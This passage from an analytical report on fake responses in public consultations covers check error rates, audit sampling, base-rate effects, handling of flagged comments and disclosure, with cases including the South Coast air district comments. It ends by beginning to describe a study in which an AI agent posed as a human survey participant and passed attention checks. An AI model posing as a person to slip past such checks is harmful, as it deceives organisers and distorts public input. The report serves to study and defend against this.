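To test this, suppose somebody adds 5,000 fake responses, all against the proposal, to the example with two groups of 10,000. The table compares what the organiser would measure with different checks. The "leaky" check stops only 7.4% of the fakes, the share of live reCAPTCHA sessions in which Sivakorn and Gottlieb's program failed. The "mild" check is invented, and it rejects 1% of the first group, 3% of the second and 80% of the fakes.

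| Situation | Real people rejected | Fakes counted | Measured support (true figure 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fakes, no check | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 5,000 fakes, no check | 0 | 5,000 | 40.0% |
| 5,000 fakes, strict check that stops them all | 2,200 | 0 | 52.0% |
| 5,000 fakes, leaky check that rejects the same real people | 2,200 | 4,630 | 41.3% |
| 5,000 fakes, mild check | 400 | 1,000 | 47.8% |

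The strict check is much better than no check when there are 5,000 fakes, but it only does harm when there are none. At about 840 fakes, using the strict check and using no check would distort the result equally, by two points. The leaky check isn't worth using, because it loses 2,200 real people and barely improves the count. A CAPTCHA could be nearly as bad if blind people fail it and AI agents pass. The mild check leaves about as large an error as the strict check but rejects fewer than a fifth as many people.

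Organisers should compare the realistic checks with each other and with having no check, using the same estimate of how many fakes to expect. For each option, they need to estimate how many real people it would keep out, including those it deters, and who those people are. Organisers also need to estimate how much the result would change because some fakes get through and some groups are rejected more than others. These estimates will be rough, but they would still rule out some popular checks.

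Accepting a fake response is also easier to undo than rejecting a real person. The organiser can remove fakes from the file later, as the British officials did. When a form rejects a real person, the organiser usually has no response to restore and no address to write to. That favours light checks on the form and more careful screening afterwards, particularly when officials want evidence.

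## Measuring how often the checks are wrong

An organiser can't look up a check's error rate, because nobody has a list of which participants were real. A company that tests a text detector on student essays knows who wrote them because it collected them for the test, but a council with 3,000 comments about a street doesn't know who wrote those. If its software flags 200, the council doesn't know how many of them came from real people, or how many of the other 2,800 are fake.

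Auditors can estimate how often a check is wrong by examining a small number of responses much more carefully than the check did and extrapolating to the rest. They should estimate both the detection rate, which is the share of fakes that the check flags, and the false flag rate, which is the share of real people it flags.

### Four ways to audit a check

The most direct method is to contact a random sample of the people named on all the responses, flagged or not. The organiser quotes each person's comment back to them, asks whether they sent it or agreed to it, and phones or writes to anyone who doesn't answer. The survey of people named in the net neutrality comments worked like this but missed the student's invented names, so an auditor should report undeliverable messages separately from unanswered ones.

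The organiser can also plant known cases. For example, 200 volunteers, including people who use screen readers, old phones or a second language, could respond honestly through the normal form while a test team submits several hundred fakes. The screening staff don't know which responses are tests, and the organiser removes them all before analysing the results. Weiss's comments on Idaho's Medicaid programme amounted to such a test, although the agency had not agreed to it. Schneier recounts in *AIs and Fake Comments* that officials accepted them as real people's concerns. If a check catches none of 1,000 planted fakes, its detection rate for fakes of that kind is almost certainly below 0.3%. But planted fakes only test the check against tricks that the test team thought of.

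Planting also helps with entry checks, where a rejected person normally leaves nothing behind. The form could let a random one in 50 visitors who fail the check continue, and store their responses separately. The organiser could then contact some of them to find out who they were.

Blind review tests whether the staff applied their rule consistently. Two reviewers judge the same mixture of flagged and unflagged responses, without seeing the flags, each other's verdicts or which side the respondent took. The percentage of responses they agree on is a poor measure of consistency, because two reviewers who each called 10% of responses fake at random would still agree 82% of the time (0.1² + 0.9²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the same reviewers instead agreed on 90% of responses, kappa would be (0.90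 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is moderate. Even perfect agreement doesn't prove them right, since both may share a mistaken idea of how bots write. Blind review works better for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a path through the form was possible, than for questions about who wrote a paragraph.

Finally, the auditor can compare the responses with an independent source, such as a population register, an electoral roll or a campaign's own records of who signed up. This works only if the auditor knows how often real people are missing from the source.

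### The South Coast comments

The Southern Californian heat pump case shows that an audit can establish little when hardly anyone replies. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have set rising sales targets for electric heaters and charged manufacturers a fee on gas ones. The district had received more than 20,000 emailed comments opposing the rules, while most agenda items attract fewer than ten comments.

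A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that sells software for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid.

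The district's staff emailed 172 of the people named on the comments to ask whether they knew about them. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent the comment and three said they knew nothing about it.

Three denials in five replies is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of false comments runs from about 15% to 95%, and any figure in that range fits the replies reasonably well. If only 15% of the comments were false, about one in 40 samples of five replies would contain three or more denials. If 95% were false, three or fewer denials would be equally rare.

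That interval is also valid only if the five people who replied were typical of everyone named, which nobody knows. Of the 172 comments, three were false, two were genuine and 167 are unknown. The false share could be anywhere from 2% (3 of 172), if all 167 people sent theirs, to 99% (170 of 172), if none did.

More generally, if a share r of the sample replies and a share p of those repliers deny sending the comment, the false share in the sample lies between

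r × p and r × p + (1 − r)

The gap between the two limits is 1 − r, the share who didn't reply. Emailing all 20,000 people would therefore have done little to narrow it. At the same reply rate, the district would have received about 580 answers, which would narrow the first interval to around four points either side of the result but leave the second at 2% to 99%. Staff could instead have picked 200 people at random and phoned, written and knocked on doors until 160 answered. If 96 of those had denied sending the comment, the false share among the 200 would lie between 48% and 68%, a range narrow enough to act on.

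An unexpected email from a government agency about a comment the recipient never sent looks like a scam, so they may not reply. Someone who did send the comment may see no need to confirm it. The first tendency makes fake comments seem rarer than they are and the second makes them seem more common, and five replies can't show which is stronger.

It also isn't clear how the district chose the 172. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that staff judged the submissions suspect from their language patterns and metadata and then contacted a small subset. If staff picked the oddest-looking emails, the result wouldn't apply to the rest, even if all 172 had answered.

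The other evidence on consent has similar problems. According to QOSHE, a Sierra Club campaigner reached four people on the list, and all four denied sending anything. With a sample that small, the true share could still be as low as 40%, and the Sierra Club had supported the rules. Groups that backed the rules have also published the names in a search tool, Public Comment Search's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, which asks people to get in touch if they did not submit the comment under their name or are unsure. The tool can uncover more cases, but people who did write have no reason to contact the site, so the number of reports can't show what share of the comments is false.

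CiviClick denies sending any email without consent or using AI to fabricate messages. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Takemura in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the company had not used AI in this campaign, although it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. He had earlier said the campaign approached more than half a million people in the region. If so, about 4% of them sent a message, which is not obviously implausible.

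The district said it could draw no definite conclusion. The thank-you email to its executive director shows that something went wrong with at least one comment, and three denials suggest problems with three more. The true number of affected comments could be anywhere from a handful to nearly all of them.

CiviClick's own records could settle much of this. The company should know when each person agreed, on which page and to what text. The LCX case showed that such records aren't enough alone, so an auditor could also phone a random sample of those people.

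### How an unmeasured number became official

Californian politicians have described the case with far more confidence than the district has. In June 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered SB 1159, a bill to exclude AI systems from the legal definition of a "person" who may take part in public business. The committee's analysis, *SB 1159* (2026), quotes the bill's author as saying that at least 20,000 AI-generated comments may have led the board to scrap its plan. A coalition of cities and counties stated that a consultant had used AI tools to generate 20,000 emails. The committee itself wrote more cautiously of "what appeared to be" AI-generated comments. The newspaper report behind these claims had noted that it was unclear how the campaign used AI.

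Nobody has measured how many of the comments were written by AI. The district asked people about consent, which is a different question. CiviClick says its AI feature asks supporters how an issue affects them, such as what a tax rise would do to their budget, and then tailors an email. A comment worded by AI could therefore still be genuine.

SB 1159 became law on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). In June, the committee described the bill as letting agencies use AI-detection tools to decide whether a submission came from AI. Its summary included no duty to test how often those tools are wrong on public comments. AB 1736, which the California Assembly Elections Committee (2026) lists as signed in July, comes closer to what the three people in South Coast complained about. It bans organisations that employ lobbyists from writing to state officials in a person's name without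 permission.

### The Bay Area, North Carolina and Ohio

Reports from three other places also show that some comments were suspect, but not how many. In each place, someone found false-looking comments by following up the ones they doubted.

In the San Francisco area, the Bay Area Council, a business group, campaigned against similar rules on gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company sent at least 85 of the letters. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a republished Sierra Club release, says that the software was Speak4 and that the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed at least ten emails were sent without the named person's consent. If those ten were among the 85, at least 12% of the 85 were false. The upper limit depends on how many of the other people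 the newspaper reached and what they said.

In the summer of 2025, the commissioners of Forsyth County, North Carolina, received 1,000 to 1,500 near-identical emails supporting a gas pipeline expansion. Soraghan (2025, *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*) reports that two commissioners replied to some of the apparent senders, who said they had not sent the emails. The pipeline company, Williams, had also used CiviClick. Williams maintained that local residents had sent every message themselves from a web page, and suggested that people might have forgotten doing so. Clevinger called CiviClick "a conduit" that doesn't run campaigns.

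Forgetting is a fair objection, and an auditor can reduce the problem by asking within days and quoting the text. But Williams's own community relations officer gave a different account to the commissioners. Asked whether people had agreed to send this particular message, he replied that they opt in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure". A person who ticked a box supporting reliable energy might well deny having written about a pipeline, and both they and the company would be telling the truth. So an auditor needs to ask what the person agreed to, and not just whether they sent the comment. (One commissioner also found it suspicious that emails came in at 3 a.m., which is weak evidence in a county with shift workers.)

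In Ohio, dozens of comments opposed Crossroads Solar, a large solar farm in Morrow County, under names suspected of being invented. Ohio Citizen Action's *Fake Comments Are Threatening a $98 Million Ohio Solar Project* describes how reporters from Canary Media looked up 34 of the suspect names in online voter and telephone listings. They confirmed one, and that person's email address didn't work.

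The value of this comparison with an independent source depends on how often the listings miss real residents. Many adults aren't registered to vote or don't appear in a phone directory. If the two listings together miss one resident in 20, a search for 680 honest commenters would fail to find 34 of them. Reporters could have measured this rate by looking up 100 people known to live in the county. The developer, which wanted the permit, had picked out the suspect comments. If it chose them because the names were missing from such listings, a second search would fail too.

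Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that the developer then recounted the comments, removing those that were duplicate, anonymous or unverifiable, and found that nearly half of the rest from nearby towns supported the project. An anonymous comment isn't necessarily fake, so that figure depends on a choice that favoured the developer, much as Broadband for America's figure did in 2017. The siting board acknowledged that some comments might be fabricated but refused the permit, saying that substantial opposition existed without them. It relied heavily on the votes of local governments, whose members are easy to identify.

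### Why the number of fakes matters

An organiser who knows both error rates exactly can still misread a flag. Suppose 100,000 responses arrive, 10% of them fake, and the check catches 90% of the fakes and flags 2% of the real people. It flags 9,000 fake responses and 1,800 real ones, so one in six flagged responses is real.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
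| Real | 1,800 | 88,200 | 90,000 |
| Total | 10,800 | 89,200 | 100,000 |

Of the 10,800 flagged responses, 1,800 (17%) came from real people. That share is higher than the 2% false flag rate because the 2% is a share of all the real people, who outnumber the fakes nine to one.

If the same check runs on a consultation in which 76% of responses are fake, it flags 68,400 fakes and 480 real people, so under 1% of the flagged responses are real. If only 1% are fake, it flags 900 fakes and 1,980 real people, and more than two-thirds of the flagged responses are real. An organiser who dropped every flagged response in the second consultation would therefore remove mostly real people, even though the check's error rates are the same in both.

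Automatic rejection is therefore riskiest in small, quiet consultations. A parish council that asks about a bus shelter probably receives very few fake responses, so most of the people its software flags will be real parishioners.

### Recovering the true share of fakes

The flagged share isn't the share of fakes either. In the example, the check flagged 10.8% of responses when 10% were fake, and the numbers could have been much further apart. Let q be the flagged share, d the detection rate, f the false flag rate and π the true share of fakes. Flagged responses are either fakes that the check caught or real people it flagged by mistake, so

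q = π × d + (1 − π) × f

Rearranging gives

π = (q − f) / (d − f)

With q = 0.108, d = 0.9 and f = 0.02, this gives 0.088 / 0.88, which is 10%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

When few responses are flagged, the estimate depends heavily on the false flag rate. If that rate were 5% instead of 2%, the same 10.8% flagged would mean that 6.8% of responses were fake. If it were 10.8%, every flagged response would have come from a real person. The detection rate matters less here, since lowering it from 90% to 70%, with the false flag rate at 2%, raises the estimate only to 12.9%. A newspaper that runs a detector over comments and reports the flagged share as "AI-written" is in effect assuming that the detector catches every AI-written comment and never flags a human one.

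The formula can also give a negative number. If a check with a supposed false flag rate of 2% flags only 1.5% of responses, π is about −0.6%. Either the borrowed rate doesn't fit this consultation, or the flagged share is low by chance in a small file.

An organiser who can audit both flagged and unflagged responses doesn't need to borrow rates from anywhere. If a is the share of flagged responses that turn out to be fake and b is the share of unflagged ones, then

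π = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Here a is 83.3% and b is 1.1%, and the formula again gives 10%. Organisers tend to forget the unflagged responses because nothing about them looks wrong. These responses also need bigger samples because few of them are fake. An auditor who checked 300 and found three fakes could conclude only that between about 200 and 2,600 of the 89,200 unflagged responses were fake.

### How many responses to check

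Suppose an auditor draws 300 rejected responses at random, establishes who sent each one and finds no real people. The true share of real people among the rejections could still reasonably be as high as about 1%. If that share is p, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit, which is roughly 3/n.

| Rejections checked, with no errors found | Share of real people is probably below (95% confidence) |
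|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A sample of 300 checks gives nearly the same limit for 90,000 rejections as for 9,000. However, 1% of 90,000 is 900 people, so a body that intends to reject 90,000 responses may want a larger sample. If the auditor finds errors, the limit rises to about 1.6% for one error in 300, 2.6% for three and 5.6% for ten.

The figures in the table hold only if the auditor resolves every case. If 30 of the 300 can't be reached, the clean result applies only to the other 270, and those 30, 10% of the sample, could all be real people. Following up thoroughly with 300 people is therefore better than emailing 10,000.

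Auditors must also compute the rates separately for each group of people, because a low average can hide a high rate in one group. In the earlier example, the check wrongly flagged 2% of 90,000 real people. Suppose 81,000 of them are native speakers, flagged at a rate of 1%, and 9,000 write in a second language, flagged at 11%. The check then wrongly flags 810 native speakers and 990 second-language writers. The average is still 2%, but second-language writers are a tenth of the people and receive more than half of the wrong flags.

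A general sample would give a poor estimate of how often the check wrongly flags second-language writers. Among 300 real people drawn at random, only about 30 would be second-language writers, and even if the check passed all 30, their false flag rate could be as high as 10%. The auditor should therefore recruit equal numbers from each group that matters. With 300 people in each group, the auditor will be able to detect a difference between false flag rates of 1% and 11%. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 4%, the auditor would need about 1,100 in each.

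Organisers seldom know which group a respondent belongs to, and a form that asked about disability and first language would put people off. Planted volunteers can tell the auditor their group in advance. An auditor who phones a sample of respondents can ask at the end of the call, when the person has already decided to help.

### Sample checks on the European Citizens' Initiative

The European Union already allows official sampling in the European Citizens' Initiative, through which a million people can ask the European Commission to propose a law, provided that enough of them come from each of at least seven member states. The organisers collect signatures on paper or online and send them to the authorities of each signatory's country. Under the EU's 2019 regulation, those authorities have three months to verify the signatures through "appropriate checks", which may rely on random sampling,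 and then certify how many are valid.

Suppose a national authority receives 200,000 signatures, checks 2,000 of them against its register and finds that 160 are invalid. That is 8%, with a margin of about 1.2 points either way, so it can estimate that between 181,600 and 186,400 signatures are valid. If the threshold is 70,000, the authority doesn't have to check the other 198,000, but if it is 185,000, the authority must check more.

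Duplicates need different treatment, because both copies rarely land in the sample. Suppose 50,000 people sign a petition twice, giving it a million signatures from 950,000 people. The chance that a 1% sample includes both signatures from one of these people is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The checkers would find about five pairs among 10,000 signatures and might conclude that duplicates make up 0.05% of the total, when the true figure is 5%. They should search the whole file for duplicates by computer, or compare each sampled signature with the whole file, and use the sample only for questions that take human effort.

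The signature checks work because signatories must give details that the authorities can look up. Depending on the country, these are an address and date of birth or the number of an identity document. Most consultations collect less, and many accept anonymous replies. A look-up can't detect stolen names, but an authority could check for them by writing to a few hundred people in its sample to ask whether they signed. The South Coast staff sent their 172 emails with less in place than such an authority, which already has a sample, a deadline and a legal duty to certify a number.

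### Secrecy and outside auditors

Organisers often decline to explain how they detected fake responses because doing so would help others avoid detection. The British health department gave similar reasons when it withheld the data it had used to flag responses in the vaping consultation, so outsiders could not verify the classification.

Knowing the exact cut-off or the full list of signals would make it easier for a cheat to avoid being flagged, which matters to an organiser who plans to use the same rule next year. But the case for secrecy is weaker than organisers tend to suggest. A determined cheat can learn a good deal by trying the form repeatedly, while an honest person whom the software rejects gets one attempt and no explanation. Secrecy also protects bad rules, since a department that had flagged responses for opposing its policy could refuse to release the data on the grounds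 that doing so would help cheats.

Outsiders need to know how often the rule was wrong, which an independent auditor can find out confidentially without publishing the rule itself. The auditor could be a national audit office, a statistics agency or a university team under a confidentiality agreement. The organiser would hand over the full file, including timings, addresses and paths through the form. The auditor would draw its own random samples from the flagged and unflagged responses, and plant test cases if the consultation was still open. It would then publish the two error rates with their confidence intervals, the rates for each group and the number of cases it couldn't resolve.

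Published error rates do little to help a cheat. Someone who reads that a check misses between 5% and 15% of fakes learns that some get through, which they probably suspected, but not which ones. A very high miss rate might encourage people to cheat, but in that case the public ought to know that the count is unreliable.

The auditor must choose the sample, because an agency that picked its own 300 examples could choose the most obvious bots and truthfully report no errors. Somebody with no stake in the policy should decide doubtful cases, such as a response that took an impossible path through the form, possibly because of a fault in the form itself.

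An audit like this is possible long after a consultation closes if the organiser keeps its logs. The British department flagged 90,835 responses in the vaping consultation. If it still holds the timings and paths it used to flag them, an outside team could examine 300 of those responses under a confidentiality agreement. If none had a plausible innocent explanation, the department could say that it had probably excluded fewer than about 900 real people, without revealing its detection methods.

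## What to do with flagged submissions and what to publish

An organiser can learn from an audit roughly how many flagged responses came from real people, but not which ones. In the earlier example of 100,000 responses, the check flagged 10,800, including 1,800 from real people. The organiser still has to decide what to do with all 10,800, and that decision largely determines how much harm the 1,800 mistakes do.

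### Five ways to treat a flagged response

| Treatment | If the flag is right | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | The fake is gone, along with any evidence of who sent it | The person loses their say, usually without finding out, and nobody can restore it |
| Hold it until the sender confirms | Most fakes stay out | The person keeps their say if they see the message and answer in time |
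| Keep it with a label | The fake still counts, unless the organiser also removes it from the totals | Readers may take the person less seriously |
| Group it with similar responses | One entry stands for thousands of copies | Something only that person mentioned may get lost in the group |
| Read its argument but don't count it | Officials can still check the argument | The person drops out of the count, but officials still hear their point |

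Deleting a flagged submission is the only option that the organiser can't undo. It is rarely necessary, because the organiser can leave a response out of the totals and still keep the file. If the FCC had deleted the suspicious uploads in 2017, reporters could not have traced them to LCX.

Holding responses for confirmation works well if the organiser tries hard enough to reach people. If the organiser messages all 10,800 flagged senders and 60% of the real ones confirm, 1,080 real people are restored and 720 are left out, whereas deletion would leave out all 1,800. If the cheats control the inboxes for 5% of the 9,000 flagged fakes, 450 fakes also return. An organiser collecting evidence should accept that trade, but one counting support for each side should first compare the 450 with the margin between them. Failure to answer a single email is weak evidence that a sender is fake, since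 the South Coast staff heard back from only five of 172 people.

Putting "Suspected AI" beside a named person's comment can amount to an accusation, and it encourages readers to ignore the comment, much as the admissions officers marked down essays they suspected were AI-written. A label does less harm if it states only what the organiser observed, such as "this text matches 4,211 others". This wording would suit the labels that H.R. 9643 would require on mass comments.

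Grouping works well for standard letters, as long as somebody reads what people added to them. Suppose 40 residents sign the same letter about lorries passing the school, and one adds that a lorry hit her son there last year. The organiser can publish the letter once, with the number of signatories, and put her sentence underneath.

For a consultation that collects evidence, the best default is to read every response and leave the flagged ones out of any count until their senders confirm them. Even a bot's comment can be useful because, as some participants in an ACUS debate on the subject pointed out, software can find typos, broken links and wrong legal citations in a proposed rule, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021). An official can check a citation without knowing who reported it, but needs to confirm the sender before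 relying on personal testimony.

### What the GAO and ACUS recommended

American agencies have long treated copies of the same letter in different ways. *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a report by congressional auditors at the GAO, examined ten agencies that receive many comments and surveyed 52 of their program offices. Seven of the ten had some internal guidance about commenters' identities, but it varied. Some agencies posted every copy of a letter and others posted one copy with a total. Practices differed even within a single agency, and the agencies did not explain them clearly. The GAO warned that this could mislead the public about who had commented and how many people had.

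The GAO made eight recommendations, each asking one agency to explain its posting policy to the public. All eight agencies had complied by March 2021, but their policies differ. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services posts every copy of an identical comment, while the Fish and Wildlife Service creates one record with a sample and the number of commenters. A letter signed by 10,000 people appears as 10,000 comments at the first agency and as one at the second. Both policies are reasonable, but a journalist who compares the two totals will be misled.

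ACUS adopted its Recommendation 2021-1 on 17 June 2021, as the think tank Free State Foundation (2021) recorded. It is advice, and agencies can ignore it. Its main points are these:

- **Mass comments.** Agencies should use software to find duplicates. They may invite campaigns to file one comment with many signatures, and may post a single example of identical comments. Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* picked out these ideas about signatures and display as relevant to the FCC.
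- **Computer-generated comments.** Agencies should flag them or store them separately where feasible, and record in the public file that they have done so.
- **Falsely attributed comments.** People should be able to report a comment filed in their name, even after the deadline, and ask the agency to remove it or take their name off.
- **Openness.** Agencies should publish their policies on all three. When they issue a final rule, they should state whether they removed any computer-generated or falsely attributed comments.

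ACUS left open whether mass comments have any value, although some participants argued that they can show how well people would comply with a rule. While ACUS was still drafting, advocacy organisations insisted in a statement published by the campaign group Free Press that comments from the general public "must not be treated as the same as fraudulent comments". They were right, because an agency that groups signed letters with comments filed under stolen names, using a heading such as "mass and fake comments", misleads anyone who reads its report.

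ACUS returned to the subject in April 2026, when it advertised for consultants to study how agencies receive, publish, analyse and answer public comments, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026). The study includes how agencies use contractors and how they buy and use AI tools. In October ACUS asked the public for views on the same subject, as Marcum and Paine note. The full membership won't consider the results until December 2027 or June 2028, and the consultants will share at most $25,000. If H.R. 9643 or a similar bill became law, agencies might have to write their policies before ACUS finished its advice.

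The announcement does not mention appeals or mistaken flags. ACUS could usefully address both, because its 2021 advice lets agencies decide whether to contact the sender of a flagged comment.

### Telling people and letting them answer

Stricter rules exist for services that check people's identities online. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US standards institute wrote mainly for federal agencies, require a process for redress, meaning a way to put things right after harm has occurred. An ordinary comment form doesn't verify identity, so these rules don't cover it, but a consultation could adopt most of them:

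1. People can find the complaints process easily on a public website, use it whatever their circumstances, and track their case.
2. Particular staff have the job of reviewing the evidence impartially, asking for more where necessary, and deciding quickly.
3. A human can overrule a decision that software has made.
4. The organisation uses what it learns from complaints to improve the check.

The third rule matters most. A companion volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) applies it to duplicate searches like the one World runs on irises. If someone's face or another biometric matches a stored record, a person must review the match before an identity service can refuse to enrol them because of it.

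A consultation can start by telling people that it has flagged them. A council might write:

> We received your response about the street closure on 4 March. We have not yet counted it, because it arrived with many others from the same internet connection. This often happens on mobile networks. To confirm that you sent it, please ring the number on our website or visit any library by 14 April. If we don't hear from you, we will still read your comments, but we will leave them out of the totals.

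This message gives the type of problem but not the exact cut-off. NIST similarly requires identity services to stop failed applicants from working out which of their details matched official records. Telling people to visit the council's website, instead of including a link, also makes the message look less like a scam.

People need another way to confirm, because they may be unable to use the one they failed. NIST recommends, but does not require, that services offer a "trusted referee" to people who fail an automated fraud check. The referee is a trained member of staff who can weigh the circumstances and must see a summary of why the person failed. In a consultation, an officer could do this by phone. The man with failing eyesight could explain in a few minutes why he opposes the bus cuts and that he asked his AI agent to send the form.

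NIST's time limits for confirmation codes suit consultations less well. A code expires after ten minutes by phone, 24 hours by email and 21 days by post within the mainland United States. The short limits work when people are waiting for the code, but someone whose response the council flags three weeks later won't be. Three weeks is a fairer limit, however the council sends the message.

People who comment anonymously are harder to reach. The worker at the chemical plant left no address, but the form could have given her a reference number to check, once the consultation closed, whether the agency had accepted her comment. If the number worked before then, a cheat could submit fakes, see which ones failed and adjust the rest. NIST likewise requires organisations to protect their complaints process against fraud.

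If 1,080 people appeal and each review takes ten minutes, one officer can finish in about five weeks, which may be less work than organisers fear. A low number of appeals doesn't show that mistakes are rare, because many people won't see the message or won't bother to appeal. NIST therefore recommends tracking, among other figures, how many people ask for redress, how long their cases take and how many start an identity check but abandon it without failing. The last figure would include some of the people who leave when they see a check, who aren't counted in the rejection rate.

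### Taking a stolen name off a comment

Under the FCC's 2017 approach, Sarah Reeves would have had to make her own public filing to disown the comment submitted in her late mother's name.

The ACUS approach is better, and an organiser can carry it out in four steps:

1. Hide the name from the public page as soon as somebody complains. This costs almost nothing, and the organiser can reverse it.
2. Check the complaint by a route that the complainant did not supply, such as a letter to the postal address on the comment. Otherwise a landlord could pose as his tenant and get her comment about damp flats removed.
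3. If the complaint holds up, take the comment out of any count but keep the text without the name. ACUS recommends an anonymised version where the agency has relied on the comment, so that readers can see what influenced the decision.
4. Look at the other comments that arrived from the same source. The South Coast executive director's thank-you email was a reason to question the other comments from that campaign, not only his own.

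Relatives should be able to complain on behalf of someone who has died.

Hiding a name after publication may not remove it from copies made elsewhere. Marcum and Paine, for example, drew their figures from two public projects that copy Regulations.gov in bulk. It is safer to notify people before publishing their names. NIST requires identity services to send a notice after each successful check, with clear instructions for anyone who wants to say they didn't take part. A consultation could send a similar notice for each comment and wait a week before publishing the name.

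### The Regulations.gov count

Organisers also have to be careful with the total number of responses, because readers tend to assume someone has checked it. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov had to state whether it contained comments from more than one person and, if so, how many people it represented. The site accepted any number from 1 to 999,999 and added it to the public total.

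The question made sense for an honest petition, but nobody verified the answer. Marcum and Haddad tested it on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, and by the next day the total had risen from 310 to more than a million. They then compared the number of comments received with the number posted for a random sample of 300 proposals. The two numbers were close for most proposals, and the table gives some for which they were not, including their own test.

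| Proposal | Received | Posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management (the test) | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | The number typed in the test |
| White House budget office, grants | 496,606 | 164,654 | Numbers that commenters typed |
| Aviation safety order for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Unproven, but probably a typed number |
| Environmental Protection Agency, protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | The agency posts one copy of each mass letter |

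The grants total, which journalists rounded to 500,000, was about three times the number posted. Some of the difference may have been legitimate, because a charity with 20,000 signatures in one file would have correctly entered 20,000. The total doesn't distinguish that charity from someone who made up a number. The waters proposal shows that a large gap can have an innocent explanation, so a reader needs to know the agency's posting policy before suspecting fraud.

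Marcum and Haddad dated the fix from archived copies of the site's code. The GSA removed the question on the afternoon of 4 September. On 10 September it changed the description of the total to the number of submissions received, "including unpublished", but left the old totals unchanged.

The new total has the opposite weakness. It counts submissions, so a petition with 50,000 signatures in one file presumably counts as one. A group that follows the ACUS suggestion to file one comment with many signatures will look much smaller than a group whose members each send a copy. The GSA could publish the number of submissions and the number of signatures claimed, and state that it has not checked the signatures.

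### What a consultation report should disclose

Publishing the result with and without the flagged responses is a good start, but both figures need error estimates. Suppose 52% of the 89,200 unflagged responses in the earlier example support the proposal, but only 5% of the 10,800 flagged ones do. Support is then 46.9% with the flagged responses and 52.0% without them. The first figure includes about 10,000 fakes, and the second leaves out about 1,800 real people.

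The audit helps show whether the majority is real. If all 1,800 of those people were opponents and all the roughly 1,000 fakes that the check missed were supporters, true support would be 50.4%, still a majority. However, an audit of 300 unflagged responses could not rule out as many as 2,600 missed fakes. If those were all supporters, true support would be 49.5%. The organiser should report that a majority probably supported the proposal but that the audit was too small to be certain.

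The British health department's 2024 report on vaping gave the number of responses received, the number excluded and a general reason. It did not estimate how many exclusions were mistakes. A fuller report would disclose:

- **Received:** the number of submissions, with any signatures claimed in petitions shown separately, and whether anyone checked them.
- **Published:** the number of responses the public can read, and why it differs from the number received.
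- **Flagged:** the number each check flagged, and how many of those the organiser restored, left out of the count or excluded altogether.
- **Reasons:** the type of evidence behind each kind of flag, such as impossible answers or copied text, without exact cut-offs.
- **Who ran the checks:** the staff, contractors and software involved, including any AI tools.
- **Estimated errors:** how many flagged responses were probably real and how many fakes probably got through, with the margins, the rates for different groups of people and the number of cases that nobody could resolve.
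- **Complaints:** how many people the organiser contacted, how many appealed and succeeded, and how many asked for their name to come off a comment.
- **Results:** the answer to each main question with and without the flagged responses.
- **Corrections:** any total that later turned out to be wrong, with the old figure, the new one and the date.

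## Checking participants in public input on AI

Checks on who is taking part in a consultation about AI can also filter people by their views on AI. People who like AI are more likely to let a chatbot draft their answers, so a detector of AI-written text will tend to remove supporters. People who distrust AI companies may leave when a form asks for a face scan, so an identity check may remove critics.

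### Who gets asked, and who checks them

AI companies usually consult the public through paid survey panels. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. A survey company recruited them to match the adult population on traits such as age and income, and the organisers screened for some familiarity with generative AI. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave and compared the answers with its own rulebook. The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a series in which about 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI.

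Organisers of public input exercises on AI rely largely on the survey panel to confirm that participants are real. Prolific, a large panel company, puts newcomers through more than 50 verification steps, including email and phone checks. These stop simple bots, but panels also pay people for each survey, which gives them a reason to have software complete it.

Governments more often publish an open call that anyone can answer. In early 2025 the White House science office asked for comments on its plan for AI and received more than 10,000. Britain's consultation on AI and copyright, which closed that February, drew more than 11,500 responses. The White House office accepted comments by email, and an email shows even less about the sender than a CAPTCHA does.

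The public also influences AI by voting on models' answers. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known voting site, a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site turns the votes into a ranking, which companies quote when they release a model.

### An AI agent that passed the attention checks

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could pass as a paid survey participant. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, ran the agent mainly on OpenAI's o4-mini. For each survey, he gave it an invented person's age, sex, race, education, income, home state and party, and it kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent with them.

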